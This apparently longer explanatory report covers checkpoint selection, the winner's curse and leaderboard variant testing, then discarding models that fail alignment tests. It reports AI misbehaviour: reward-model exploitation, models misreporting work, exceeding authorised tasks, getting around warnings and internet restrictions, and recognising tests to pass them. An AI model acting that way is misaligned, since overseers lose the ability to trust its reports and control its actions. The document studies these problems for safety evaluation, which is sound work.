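The numbers contain no references to cats, so a filter that looks for the trait would keep all of them. Cloud's team found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and other researchers found it in a small Gemma model. Researchers dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers cannot easily test that explanation on the GPT models.

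## Keeping the best-scoring checkpoint

A training run can produce dozens of checkpoints, and the developer usually keeps one. If the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest test score, part of that score is luck, because every test is noisy. Even a checkpoint that is currently the best can be a worse starting point than another for the next stage of training.

In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) saved a checkpoint every 25 steps and at the end of each run, which gave them 10 to 31 candidates. In a typical run, the best checkpoint's accuracy was 3.5 percentage points higher than the worst's.

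Developers usually compare checkpoints on validation data, which are examples they hold out of training. They can choose the checkpoint with the lowest loss on the reference answers, or have each checkpoint write its own answers and count the correct ones. They can also skip the comparison and keep the last checkpoint.

### The winner's curse

Suppose a developer has ten independent checkpoints. Their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the test adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point. Assume that both follow normal distributions. Independent variances add, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of

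√(0.5² + 1²) ≈ 1.12 points.

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The best-scoring checkpoint's measured lead over the average checkpoint is therefore about 1.72 points (1.54 × 1.12).

True ability accounts for 20% of the total variance (0.25 of 1.25), so with normal distributions, 20% of a measured lead is real on average. The winner's expected true lead is therefore about 0.34 points, and the other 1.38 points are luck, which will not carry over to new questions. Statisticians call this the winner's curse.

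| Checkpoints | Test noise | Measured lead | Expected true lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 point | 1.72 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.5 points | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 10 | None | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 1 point | 2.80 | 0.56 |

Halving the noise in the scores takes about four times as many questions. With less noise, the best-scoring checkpoint has a smaller measured lead but is actually a better model. Comparing more checkpoints also produces a better winner, but most of the increase in its measured lead is luck.

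Real checkpoints are not independent. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) notes that nearby checkpoints share history, so they tend to have similar abilities. They also tend to get the same test questions wrong. If every pair of checkpoints had a correlation of 0.75 in both true ability and noise, both leads would halve, to about 0.86 and 0.17 points. The developer would gain less from choosing the best-scoring checkpoint, and the same share of the apparent gain would be luck.

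Chang and colleagues measured the winner's curse directly. They split the test questions into two halves and chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on one half. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 points on that half and by 0.05 points on the other.

They also used separate validation data to choose checkpoints, then tested them on new questions. One method, which needs no correct answers, finds the most common answer to each question among all the checkpoints and picks the checkpoint that gives those answers most often. The table shows the average difference from the last checkpoint, in percentage points, with about 310 validation examples in mathematics and 1,024 in commonsense reasoning.

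| Method of choosing | Mathematics | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|
| Most correct answers | +0.01 | +0.09 |
| Most agreement with other checkpoints | +0.15 | +0.12 |
| Lowest loss | −0.70 | −0.96 |

None of the four gains is statistically distinguishable from zero, but both losses are. With only 32 validation examples, choosing the checkpoint with the most correct answers did worse than keeping the last one, by about 0.3 points in mathematics and 0.8 points in commonsense reasoning. The calculation above compares the best-scoring checkpoint with an average one, but the last checkpoint has had the most training and may be better than average. If it is, a noisy test can lead a developer to discard it for a worse one.

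These fine-tuning runs lasted at most 756 steps, and keeping the last checkpoint is not always safe. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a reinforcement-learning run whose scores peaked early and then collapsed because the model had learned to exploit the reward model that scored its answers. A developer with only that run would need an earlier checkpoint.

Luck can also mislead researchers who compare training methods at a single checkpoint. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether training first on artificial sequences improves a language model. In one comparison, the model trained this way scored 2.93 points higher on a grammar test at the last checkpoint, but 0.28 points lower on average over six checkpoints.

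### Making the comparison less noisy

Open-ended answers are harder to score than multiple-choice questions, and developers often use another language model to judge them. Xu, Li and Salas (2026), in *Robust Checkpoint Selection for Multimodal LLMs via Multi-Stage Evaluation and Stability-Aware Ranking*, studied this problem for models that answer questions about images. They repeatedly compared checkpoints on random subsets of 500 to 800 examples, drawn from a set of about 2,400, to see how often the same checkpoint won.

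When the judge scored each answer separately, the consistency of the winner was 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Good answers all received similar scores, and a correct price on a receipt could score differently depending on its wording. When the judge ranked the answers of four to six checkpoints side by side, consistency rose to 0.82. Comparing finalists in pairs raised it to 0.89.

The choice of images also affected how consistently the test ranked checkpoints. Many images contained text so blurred that even people could not tell whether an answer was right. With these images in the test, the order of two checkpoints reversed between subsets 32.5% of the time. After the researchers selected images with more readable text, this fell to 11.2%.

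A judge can choose the same checkpoint every time and still not choose the one users would prefer, for example if it always favors long answers. The subsets also came from one collection and shared many examples, so results on new images would probably vary more. Still, side-by-side comparisons showed a clearer difference between checkpoints than separate scoring did. The checkpoint from step 2,000 beat the one from step 12,000 in 69% of side-by-side rankings, against 57% with separate scores.

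### The lowest loss and preference training

Choosing checkpoints by loss did badly in Chang and colleagues' experiments, and worse in earlier work. In *Instruct-SkillMix* (2024), the checkpoint with the lowest loss came after two epochs of fine-tuning. With a correction for answer length, it won 16.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests how well models follow instructions. The checkpoint chosen for the quality of its answers came after 11 epochs and won 29.8%.

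A model that has become very confident in its own wording has a high loss when the reference answer uses different words, even if its own answer is just as good.

The problem can carry over into preference training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Select Before Use* that starting preference training from the fine-tuned checkpoint with the lowest validation loss often leads to a worse model. They attribute this to a conflict between the two stages, since fine-tuning rewards imitation of good responses while preference training depends on the model's ability to tell good responses from bad ones.

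Direct preference optimization shows why the choice matters. The fine-tuned checkpoint serves both as the starting point and as a fixed reference, and training tries to increase

[log *p*(good) − log *p*_ref(good)] − [log *p*(bad) − log *p*_ref(bad)],

where *p* is the probability under the model in training and *p*_ref is the probability under the reference. Suppose checkpoint A gives the good response a log probability of −40 and the bad one −38, while checkpoint B gives them −45 and −50. A imitates the good response better, so it has the lower loss, but it prefers the bad response. Training rewards improvement over the reference, so A can improve the gap by 1 and still prefer the bad response. B prefers the good one from the start.

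Li, Wu and colleagues propose choosing the checkpoint with RewardRank, a measure that estimates how well a checkpoint already matches the preferences that the next stage will teach. It requires no additional training. In the best case they report, using the recipe for Zephyr, a chatbot released in 2023, this raised the length-corrected win rate by 67.6% relative to other ways of choosing, enough to turn a win rate of 10% into about 17%.

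The original *Zephyr* (2023) report contains an early sign of the same problem. The best model came from one epoch of fine-tuning followed by three of preference training. When its developers fine-tuned for more than one epoch, longer preference training made the model worse.

### The best starting point for reinforcement learning

Choosing a checkpoint by the quality of its answers avoids the problem with loss, but can still select a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning on mathematics. In one set of models based on Llama 3 8B, scores after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning.

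Repeating the fine-tuning data was one cause of the mismatch between scores before and after reinforcement learning. A model fine-tuned for eight epochs scored higher than one fine-tuned for two, but ended up worse after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest examples had a similar effect. These examples were easy to learn and raised scores quickly, but the model then gained less from reinforcement learning than one fine-tuned on examples of varied length.

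The researchers found two better predictors. One was pass@*k* with a large *k*, since a model that already finds more solutions gives reinforcement learning more correct answers to reinforce. The other was loss on held-out reasoning examples, which rises when a model overfits its training data. Kang and colleagues suggest using loss alongside test scores, rather than alone, to rule out any candidate that has both a lower score and a higher loss than another.

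Pass@*k* is also an unreliable guide. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared several fine-tuning methods and found that pass@*k* did not always rank them correctly. On a small Qwen model, the method with the best score before reinforcement learning produced the worst model afterwards.

Sometimes two checkpoints get the same test score, but one improves faster with further training. Beam's developers rewrote their fine-tuning examples to make the reasoning shorter and less formulaic. The new checkpoint started with the same score as the old one but improved much faster under identical reinforcement learning. A developer who compared the two only by score could easily have discarded the better one.

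### Too much pretraining

A similar reversal can happen between pretraining and fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. The checkpoint at 3 trillion tokens was better than the one at 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but afterward it was more than 2% worse on several standard tests and about as good as a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

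To find out why, they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of much smaller models. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise damaged its predictions. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate had a similar effect. Suppose longer pretraining lowers a model's loss from 3.5 to 3.3 and then to 3.2, but the loss added by fine-tuning grows from 0.1 to 0.2 and then to 0.4. The final losses are 3.6, 3.5 and 3.6, so the middle checkpoint is the best one to fine-tune.

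Gentler fine-tuning reduces the damage but can also limit what the model learns. The effect did not appear in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is roughly 400 tokens per parameter, compared with about 3,000 for the smaller model, so larger models might show it after longer training.

Two later papers link this fragility to the learning rate. Developers usually lower the rate toward the end of pretraining, which helps the model settle. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) finds that lowering the rate also makes the model sharper, meaning that small changes to its weights alter its predictions more. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), a higher peak learning rate gave a better balance between learning a new task and forgetting old ones, even when it made the base model slightly worse. Training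 length also seems to matter, because Springer's team lowered the rate to zero in all of its small models and still found more damage in those trained longer.

### Averaging checkpoints

Developers can also average the weights of several checkpoints,

*θ*_avg = (*θ*₁ + *θ*₂ + … + *θ_n*) / *n*,

where each *θ* is the full list of weights in one checkpoint. The result is a single model that costs no more to run than any of the originals. According to the short history in *QAM* (2026), researchers were averaging checkpoints from one training run by 2018. Model soups, which Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues introduced in 2022, extend the idea to separately fine-tuned models.

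A model with a single weight *w* illustrates when averaging checkpoints works. If the loss is *w*², checkpoints at −1 and 1 both have a loss of 1, and their average, 0, has a loss of 0. Training often bounces between the sides of a valley like this, and the average lies near the bottom. But if the loss is (*w*² − 1)², the same two checkpoints are at the bottoms of separate valleys, where the loss is 0, and their average has a loss of 1. Averaging therefore suits checkpoints that are close enough together to share a valley.

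*Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (ByteDance, 2025) tested checkpoint averaging at large scale. Averaging checkpoints from the constant-learning-rate phase of pretraining raised a 13-billion-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a programming test, from 31.1% to 36.6%, and a 100-billion-parameter model's score from 54.3% to 61.6%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the larger gain is about 12 problems, but average scores across many tests also improved.

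A developer can get much of this gain without averaging, by lowering the learning rate. In a second experiment, ByteDance continued one run at a constant learning rate and lowered the rate in another. Averaged checkpoints from the first run were clearly better than the second run early on, but only about as good by the end. A developer can therefore use averaging to estimate how good a model will be after the rate is lowered, without doing that training.

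Averaging checkpoints can also produce a worse model than not averaging, as it did after 204 billion tokens of training when the checkpoints were 16 billion tokens apart. Ten checkpoints at that spacing go back to about 60 billion tokens, when the weights were still changing quickly. The benefit may also fade with further training. Models that continued from averaged weights started with slightly lower loss but ended with about the same loss as those that continued from a single checkpoint.

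Other developers report mixed results from averaging checkpoints. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that averaging the last six pretraining checkpoints, all within about 8 billion tokens, produced a model that consistently beat each of the six. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) found only small gains on German tests, along with trade-offs, and does not credit averaging as a decisive source of ability. The checkpoints it averaged came from after the learning rate had come down, when there was probably less fluctuation left to remove.

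Equal averaging uses no test scores, so it avoids the winner's curse. Some methods instead give more weight to checkpoints with better scores. For fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model, *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging* (2025) reports that weights based on training loss give up to 5% higher accuracy than equal averaging. For pretraining, *Extra-Merge* (2026) found that equal weights gave the lowest and most stable loss.

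### Publishing the best of many variants

The winner's curse also affects public rankings when a developer tests many model variants and publishes only the best score. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and these votes determine each model's rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that the site let a few companies test variants privately and withhold the results. Meta tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4, and Google, OpenAI and Amazon also tested extensively.

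Suppose 27 variants are equally good and each rating has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest-scoring variant will be rated about 20 points above its true level on average. On the usual scale, a model rated 20 points above another is expected to win about 53% of votes between them. A competitor that submits only one equally good model gets no such advantage. Singh and colleagues confirmed in simulations and in tests with their own variants that choosing the best score raises a developer's rating.

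Some of the winner's lead may be real but limited to the Arena. Votes are only a proxy for usefulness, so choosing by votes favours whatever voters like, including a style that adds nothing to the answer. Companies that test more variants also collect more of the site's questions and votes, which they can use for training. One experiment measured the effect of such training on ArenaHard, a test built from questions similar to the Arena's. Raising the share of Arena data in a model's training from 0% to 70% increased its win rate on the test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Singh and colleagues interpret such gains as overfitting to the Arena rather than general improvement.

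Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise. They disclose this, and that Cohere tested private variants for the study. In November 2024, they asked the site's organisers why one of Cohere's models appeared in so few comparisons. The organisers promised consistent sampling in a policy published the next month, but Singh and colleagues report that the disparities continued.

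They accept that private testing has legitimate uses, but want the site to limit it, for example to three variants per company at a time, and to publish every score permanently. Readers could then see how many variants a company had tested and judge how much of the winner's lead was probably luck.

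## Discarding model variants that fail an alignment test

Developers also choose between models by how they behave. An alignment test might check whether a model stays within the limits of its task or reports honestly on its own work. A developer whose model fails can discard it and train another, or keep training the same model until it passes. Discarding is more expensive because it can take several training runs to get one usable model, and the developer may also have to reject its most capable candidate. The argument for discarding is that a pass is better evidence of alignment when the model hasn't been trained until it passes.

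### What a pass is worth

Suppose a developer has a long list of ideas for training an aligned model, and 10% of them work. The developer picks an idea at random, uses it to train a model, and tests the model only after training. The test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 models.

| | Aligned | Misaligned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
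| Pass | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Fail | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned. Bayes' rule gives the same answer:

P(aligned | pass) = (0.9 × 0.1) / (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.09 / 0.18 = 50%.

Passing the test raises the probability that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%, but only 18% of models pass, so the developer has to train about 5.6 models for each one that passes. Adding a second test, equally accurate and with independent errors, would raise the probability to 90% and the number of training runs to about 11.

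The calculation is easier to adapt in terms of odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned).

The fraction is called the likelihood ratio. It is 9 in this example, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

When aligned models are rare, most models that pass a weak test are still misaligned. If 1% of candidates are aligned and aligned ones are twice as likely to pass, the odds go from 1:99 to 2:99, and a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Using several weak tests can help if their errors are independent. Suppose 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones pass each test. Passing seven such tests multiplies the odds that a model is aligned by 128, which raises the probability to 56%. But more than half of the aligned models would fail at least one test, and the developer would need about 118 training runs for each model that passed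 all seven.

### Training a model to pass

Penalising the model during training whenever it fails the test takes less compute than discarding variants. But training changes the weights in small steps that reduce the penalty, so if a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass without making it aligned, training may result in that change. In the worst case, every model passes, the likelihood ratio falls to 1, and a passing model has the same 10% chance of being aligned as an untested one. This is an example of Goodhart's law, and Wong and colleagues saw something similar when they penalised cheating that a monitor flagged. Testing only at the end avoids the problem because the result never influences the weights of the model under test.

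Training on a test can still be the better choice, because it may increase the share of models that are aligned. If it makes the test useless as evidence but raises that share from 10% to 60%, the developer has a 60% chance of an aligned model after one run. Saving the test for the end gives a 50% chance after an average of 5.6 runs. If training on the test raises the share to only 30%, saving it is better, provided the developer can afford the extra runs.

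Which of these happens depends on the rest of the training. A small penalty will change little if the other objectives strongly reward behaviour that fails the test, but it could be enough to make a misaligned model pass if they reward passing and failing about equally. The timing of the penalty probably matters too. Early in training, a model may be too weak to fake good behaviour, so the penalty might shape what it goes on to learn, whereas a more capable model later in training might learn only how to pass. These arguments are plausible, but nobody has measured the size of either effect in a large model.

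A developer can train on some proxies for alignment and save others for the final test. Ordinary fine-tuning already rewards two such proxies, helpful answers and honest ones.

Some tests are harmful even if developers use them only at the end. Suppose a test favours models that admit few mistakes. An aligned model with minor faults may admit them, while a misaligned one denies having any. If 10% of models are aligned, and 60% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones pass, a passing model has only a 7% chance of being aligned, so the developer would do better to keep the first model without testing it.

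### When candidates share a flaw

The 50% figure assumes that each candidate has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. Real candidates usually come from the same team and use much of the same data, so they may all have the same flaw.

In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every candidate is aligned and a 90% chance that none is. If the test's errors are still independent across candidates, a first candidate that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, as before. But each failure before a pass is evidence that the whole set is misaligned.

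| Failures before the first pass | Probability of alignment, independent candidates | Probability of alignment, all candidates alike |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1.2% |

A developer who keeps trying will eventually get a candidate that passes, whether or not the candidates are aligned. Averaged over all possible numbers of failures, the final model therefore has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without the test.

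A less extreme case is probably closer to reality. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the developer's general approach is sound. If it is, 20% of candidates are aligned, and if it isn't, none are. The overall share of aligned candidates is still 10%. A model that passes the test is aligned 69% of the time if the approach is sound and never if it is unsound, so a developer who keeps testing candidates until one passes has a 35% chance of ending up with an aligned model.

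The number of variants that failed an alignment test affects how strong the evidence is for the one that passed. Singh and colleagues' argument for publishing every variant's leaderboard score therefore applies to failed alignment tests too.

*Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models* (Kalai, 2025) proposes testing a training program by running it in many simulated worlds, each with its own synthetic data and its own definition of failure. If the program produced no failures in 100 randomly chosen worlds, a true failure rate above about 3% would be unlikely. This bound applies to the real world only if the real world could plausibly have come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The method would take a lot of compute, since every simulated world requires its own training run. Kalai, who works on safety at OpenAI, presents it as a research direction and acknowledges that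 it needs to become much more efficient.

### Learning from failures and reusing tests

After a model fails a test, developers rarely choose their next idea at random. Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers audit a model several times during fine-tuning, using different methods. If they found a warning sign, they would look for the cause, such as a badly designed reward or a batch of poorly labelled data. They would then go back to an earlier point in the fine-tuning, change the process and try again.

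Learning from failures can be much more efficient than random replacement. If the developer in the first example fixes a real cause of misalignment and raises the share of aligned candidates from 10% to 30%, the chance that a passing model is aligned rises from 50% to 79%. But the change might remove only the symptom that the test detects. If the share stays at 10% and half of misaligned models now pass, that chance falls from 50% to 17%. The developer would see more models pass in both cases.

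A model can in practice fall between passing and failing, as Anthropic's own example shows. In tests, partly trained versions of Claude 3.7 exploited flaws in how coding tasks were scored. Changes to the fine-tuning reduced the problem without eliminating it, and Anthropic decided that the model was still worth releasing.

Reusing the same tests creates selection pressure, even if no one trains directly on them. Suppose a set of tests catches 99% of misaligned models, and all of a developer's attempts produce misaligned models. The chance that at least one passes is 1% after one attempt and 63% after 100. Changes between attempts could raise that chance further, since a developer keeps the changes that improve test results.

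Anthropic suggests that the number of safe repetitions depends on the quality and variety of the tests. A handful could be too many with only two or three tests and some bad luck, while thousands might do little damage with excellent versions of all the methods listed in the essay. The second estimate is optimistic, because thousands of attempts are safe only if the tests miss far fewer than one misaligned model in a thousand or the developer's changes soon start producing aligned models. The essay notes that such estimates depend on how common misalignment was to begin with.

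It recommends adding new tests late in the process as the number of attempts grows. It also suggests that researchers check the tests by deliberately trying to build a misaligned model that can pass them all. If they succeed, the tests need work, but a failure is weaker evidence that the tests are adequate, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

### Selection over many generations

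The same pressure can build up over years, as developers reuse the data and methods behind models that scored well. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) studied this with a simulated population of models. Each model is a set of beliefs, and each belief has one number for its true value to the world and another, its alignment signal, for how good it looks on a test. A belief is deceptive if it looks good but has negative true value.

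In the simplest version, the two numbers come from a normal distribution with correlation *ρ*. The expected share of deceptive beliefs at the start is

1/4 − arcsin(*ρ*)/(2π),

which is 25% if the signal is unrelated to value, 10% if *ρ* is 0.8 and zero if *ρ* is 1.

Each test question activates a few of a model's beliefs, and the model's score *F* is the average signal of the activated beliefs. The chance that model *i* becomes a parent of the next generation is proportional to *e*^(*βF_i*), where *β* sets the strength of selection. If one model scores 0.5 and another 0.4, the first is about 1.1 times as likely to be chosen when *β* is 1 and 4.5 times as likely when *β* is 15. Children copy their parents' beliefs, and in some versions a few beliefs then change at random, which Eicher calls mutation.

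With *ρ* at 0, the share of deceptive beliefs rose from an expected 25% to an average of 35% over 50 runs. With *ρ* at 1, there were none. Final test scores stayed between 0.39 and 0.43 across the whole range, so an observer who saw only the scores could not have told a population with deceptive beliefs from one without them. Stronger selection made populations settle sooner but had little effect on their final state.

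A second version draws beliefs from good, neutral and deceptive groups. When the deceptive group supplied only 10% of the beliefs available at the start, the final share of deceptive beliefs was 32%. Some of that increase may come from the simulation counting any belief with a positive signal and negative value as deceptive, including beliefs from the neutral group, whose average value is barely above zero.

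In the last set of simulations, Eicher tried improving the tests over time. One change added questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs. Another gradually raised the correlation between signal and value, as if evaluators were becoming more skilled. The table shows the differences from a population with fixed tests and no mutation.

| Change | Test score | True value | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
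| New questions | +0.010 | −0.060 | – |
| More skilled evaluators | −0.101 | +0.048 | −0.044 |
| Both, plus mutation | −0.006 | +0.122 | −0.087 |

The two smallest changes in test score are not statistically distinguishable from zero, and the increase in value from more skilled evaluators is borderline. New questions alone made the results slightly worse. Combining all three changes worked best, but Eicher did not test them in pairs, so it is unclear whether all three were necessary.

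These results give limited support to Anthropic's advice to keep improving the tests. The simulation assumes that evaluators can get better at recognising true value, which is the hard part in practice. It also treats beliefs as separate items whose effects simply add up.

The simulation provides little evidence about capability costs, because its test score measures how aligned a model appears and nothing in it represents how well a model writes code or answers questions. Eicher describes the lower scores that came with more skilled evaluators as economically destructive, on the assumption that people use high-scoring models more.

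### The cost in ability

Suppose a developer trains 20 candidates whose abilities follow the same normal distribution. The best candidate's expected ability is 1.87 standard deviations above average. If four candidates pass the alignment test (roughly the pass rate in the first example) and passing is unrelated to ability, the expected ability of the best of those four is 1.03 standard deviations above average. The test therefore lowers the expected ability of the best available candidate by 0.84 standard deviations.

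This loss is larger when the candidates' benchmark scores vary more. The expected loss is about 0.4 points if the scores have a standard deviation of half a point, as might happen with small changes in fine-tuning, and about 4.2 points if the standard deviation is five points.

The calculation also assumes that the developer can tell which candidate is best, but the top scorer's true ability tends to be lower than its score suggests (the winner's curse). If measured and true ability have a correlation of 0.5, the expected loss of true ability halves, to 0.42 standard deviations, because choosing among all 20 candidates would also have worked less well.

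The result changes more when ability is related to passing. Suppose each candidate gets a numerical score on the alignment test and the top four pass. The table gives approximate results for different correlations between that score and ability.

| Correlation between ability and alignment score | Best ability among the four that pass | Loss compared with the best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 1.59 | 0.28 |
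| +0.3 | 1.39 | 0.48 |
| 0 | 1.03 | 0.84 |
| −0.3 | 0.59 | 1.28 |
| −0.5 | 0.26 | 1.61 |

At a correlation of −0.5, the best passing model is only slightly better than an average candidate. The correlation could plausibly be positive or negative. A more capable model may interpret its instructions more accurately and so follow them more closely. But a model that persists with difficult tasks may be more likely to ignore a limit that prevents it from finishing them.

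A developer can avoid the loss of ability by training more candidates. If one in five passes and passing is unrelated to ability, 100 candidates yield 20 that pass, and the best should be as good as the best of the original 20. This requires five times as much training, which may be feasible for short fine-tuning runs that start from the same base model, but not for repeated pretraining of the largest models. Candidates that share a base model are also more likely to share a flaw.

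### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is a rare public example of a company rejecting a nearly finished model for its behaviour. OpenAI announced the decision on 28 September 2026. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) says that the model misreported its work in some tests, and did so more often than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. The model also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking with the user. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe. These details come from an interview that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave to the Wall Street Journal.

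Jain also described a trade-off, which Mint reports as a choice for OpenAI between more persistence and less risk of unauthorised behaviour. The new model was less prone to "laziness", meaning it gave up less easily when a task became difficult. The trade-off would be an example of a negative correlation between ability and passing the alignment test, at least for tasks that require persistence.

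Other OpenAI models show the opposite pattern. The company released GPT-6.1 Sol, an upgrade to its cheaper GPT-6 Sol, soon after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives OpenAI's results on two safety tests, where lower scores are better.

| Test | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in computer-use safety tests | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
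| Attempts to get around warnings | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

Safety improved along with capability across three OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Sol is more capable than GPT-6 Sol, and GPT-6 Astra is generally the most capable of the three. But three models from one company are far too few to estimate a correlation, and OpenAI trained all of them to be both safe and capable.

Results for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, also show why one test is not enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model faced with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted targets. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without the safeguards used in the public product, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. But Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. The two tests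 involve different situations, so both results can be correct.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but planned to keep its base model and use it for further reinforcement learning towards later GPT-6 models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal's report. This resembles the cycle in Anthropic's essay, where developers return to an earlier stage of training after a model fails a test. Reusing the base model saves the cost of new pretraining, but any flaw in it will remain in the next candidate unless the new training corrects it.

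GPT-6.1 Sol made up for some of what users had lost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* advertises nearly the ability of GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. GPT-6.1 Sol came within 2.1 percentage points of GPT-6 Astra on a test of computer use, though it was further behind on some scientific work. These comparisons are with the Astra model that was already available, so they don't show how GPT-6.1 Sol compares with the one OpenAI withheld.

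OpenAI released the next Astra model, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026, seven weeks after the announcement. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new model for the hardest projects and claims better results with less output. OpenAI's safety report on the new models, quoted in thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that they performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. Inaccurate reporting was also one of the reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. Without comparable results for that model, outsiders can't tell whether the new one improved on it or met a lower standard.

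GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that this makes similar test results less reassuring. A misaligned model that recognises a test might behave better during it than in ordinary use. If half the misaligned models in the first example recognised the test and always passed it, the chance that a passing model is aligned would fall from 50% to 15%.

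How much ability was lost by rejecting GPT-6.1 Astra is unknown. News reports describe the unreleased model as better at complex tasks but give no benchmark scores. To measure the loss, OpenAI would have to compare it with the best version that passed the alignment test, using the same ability tests for both. GPT-6.2 Astra would be an imperfect stand-in for that version because it also benefited from several more weeks of work.

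The failed tests caused only part of the seven-week delay. OpenAI had already paused training of its most capable models in September, after a different model got around restrictions on its internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had cut off the models' internet access and only recently resumed training when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.
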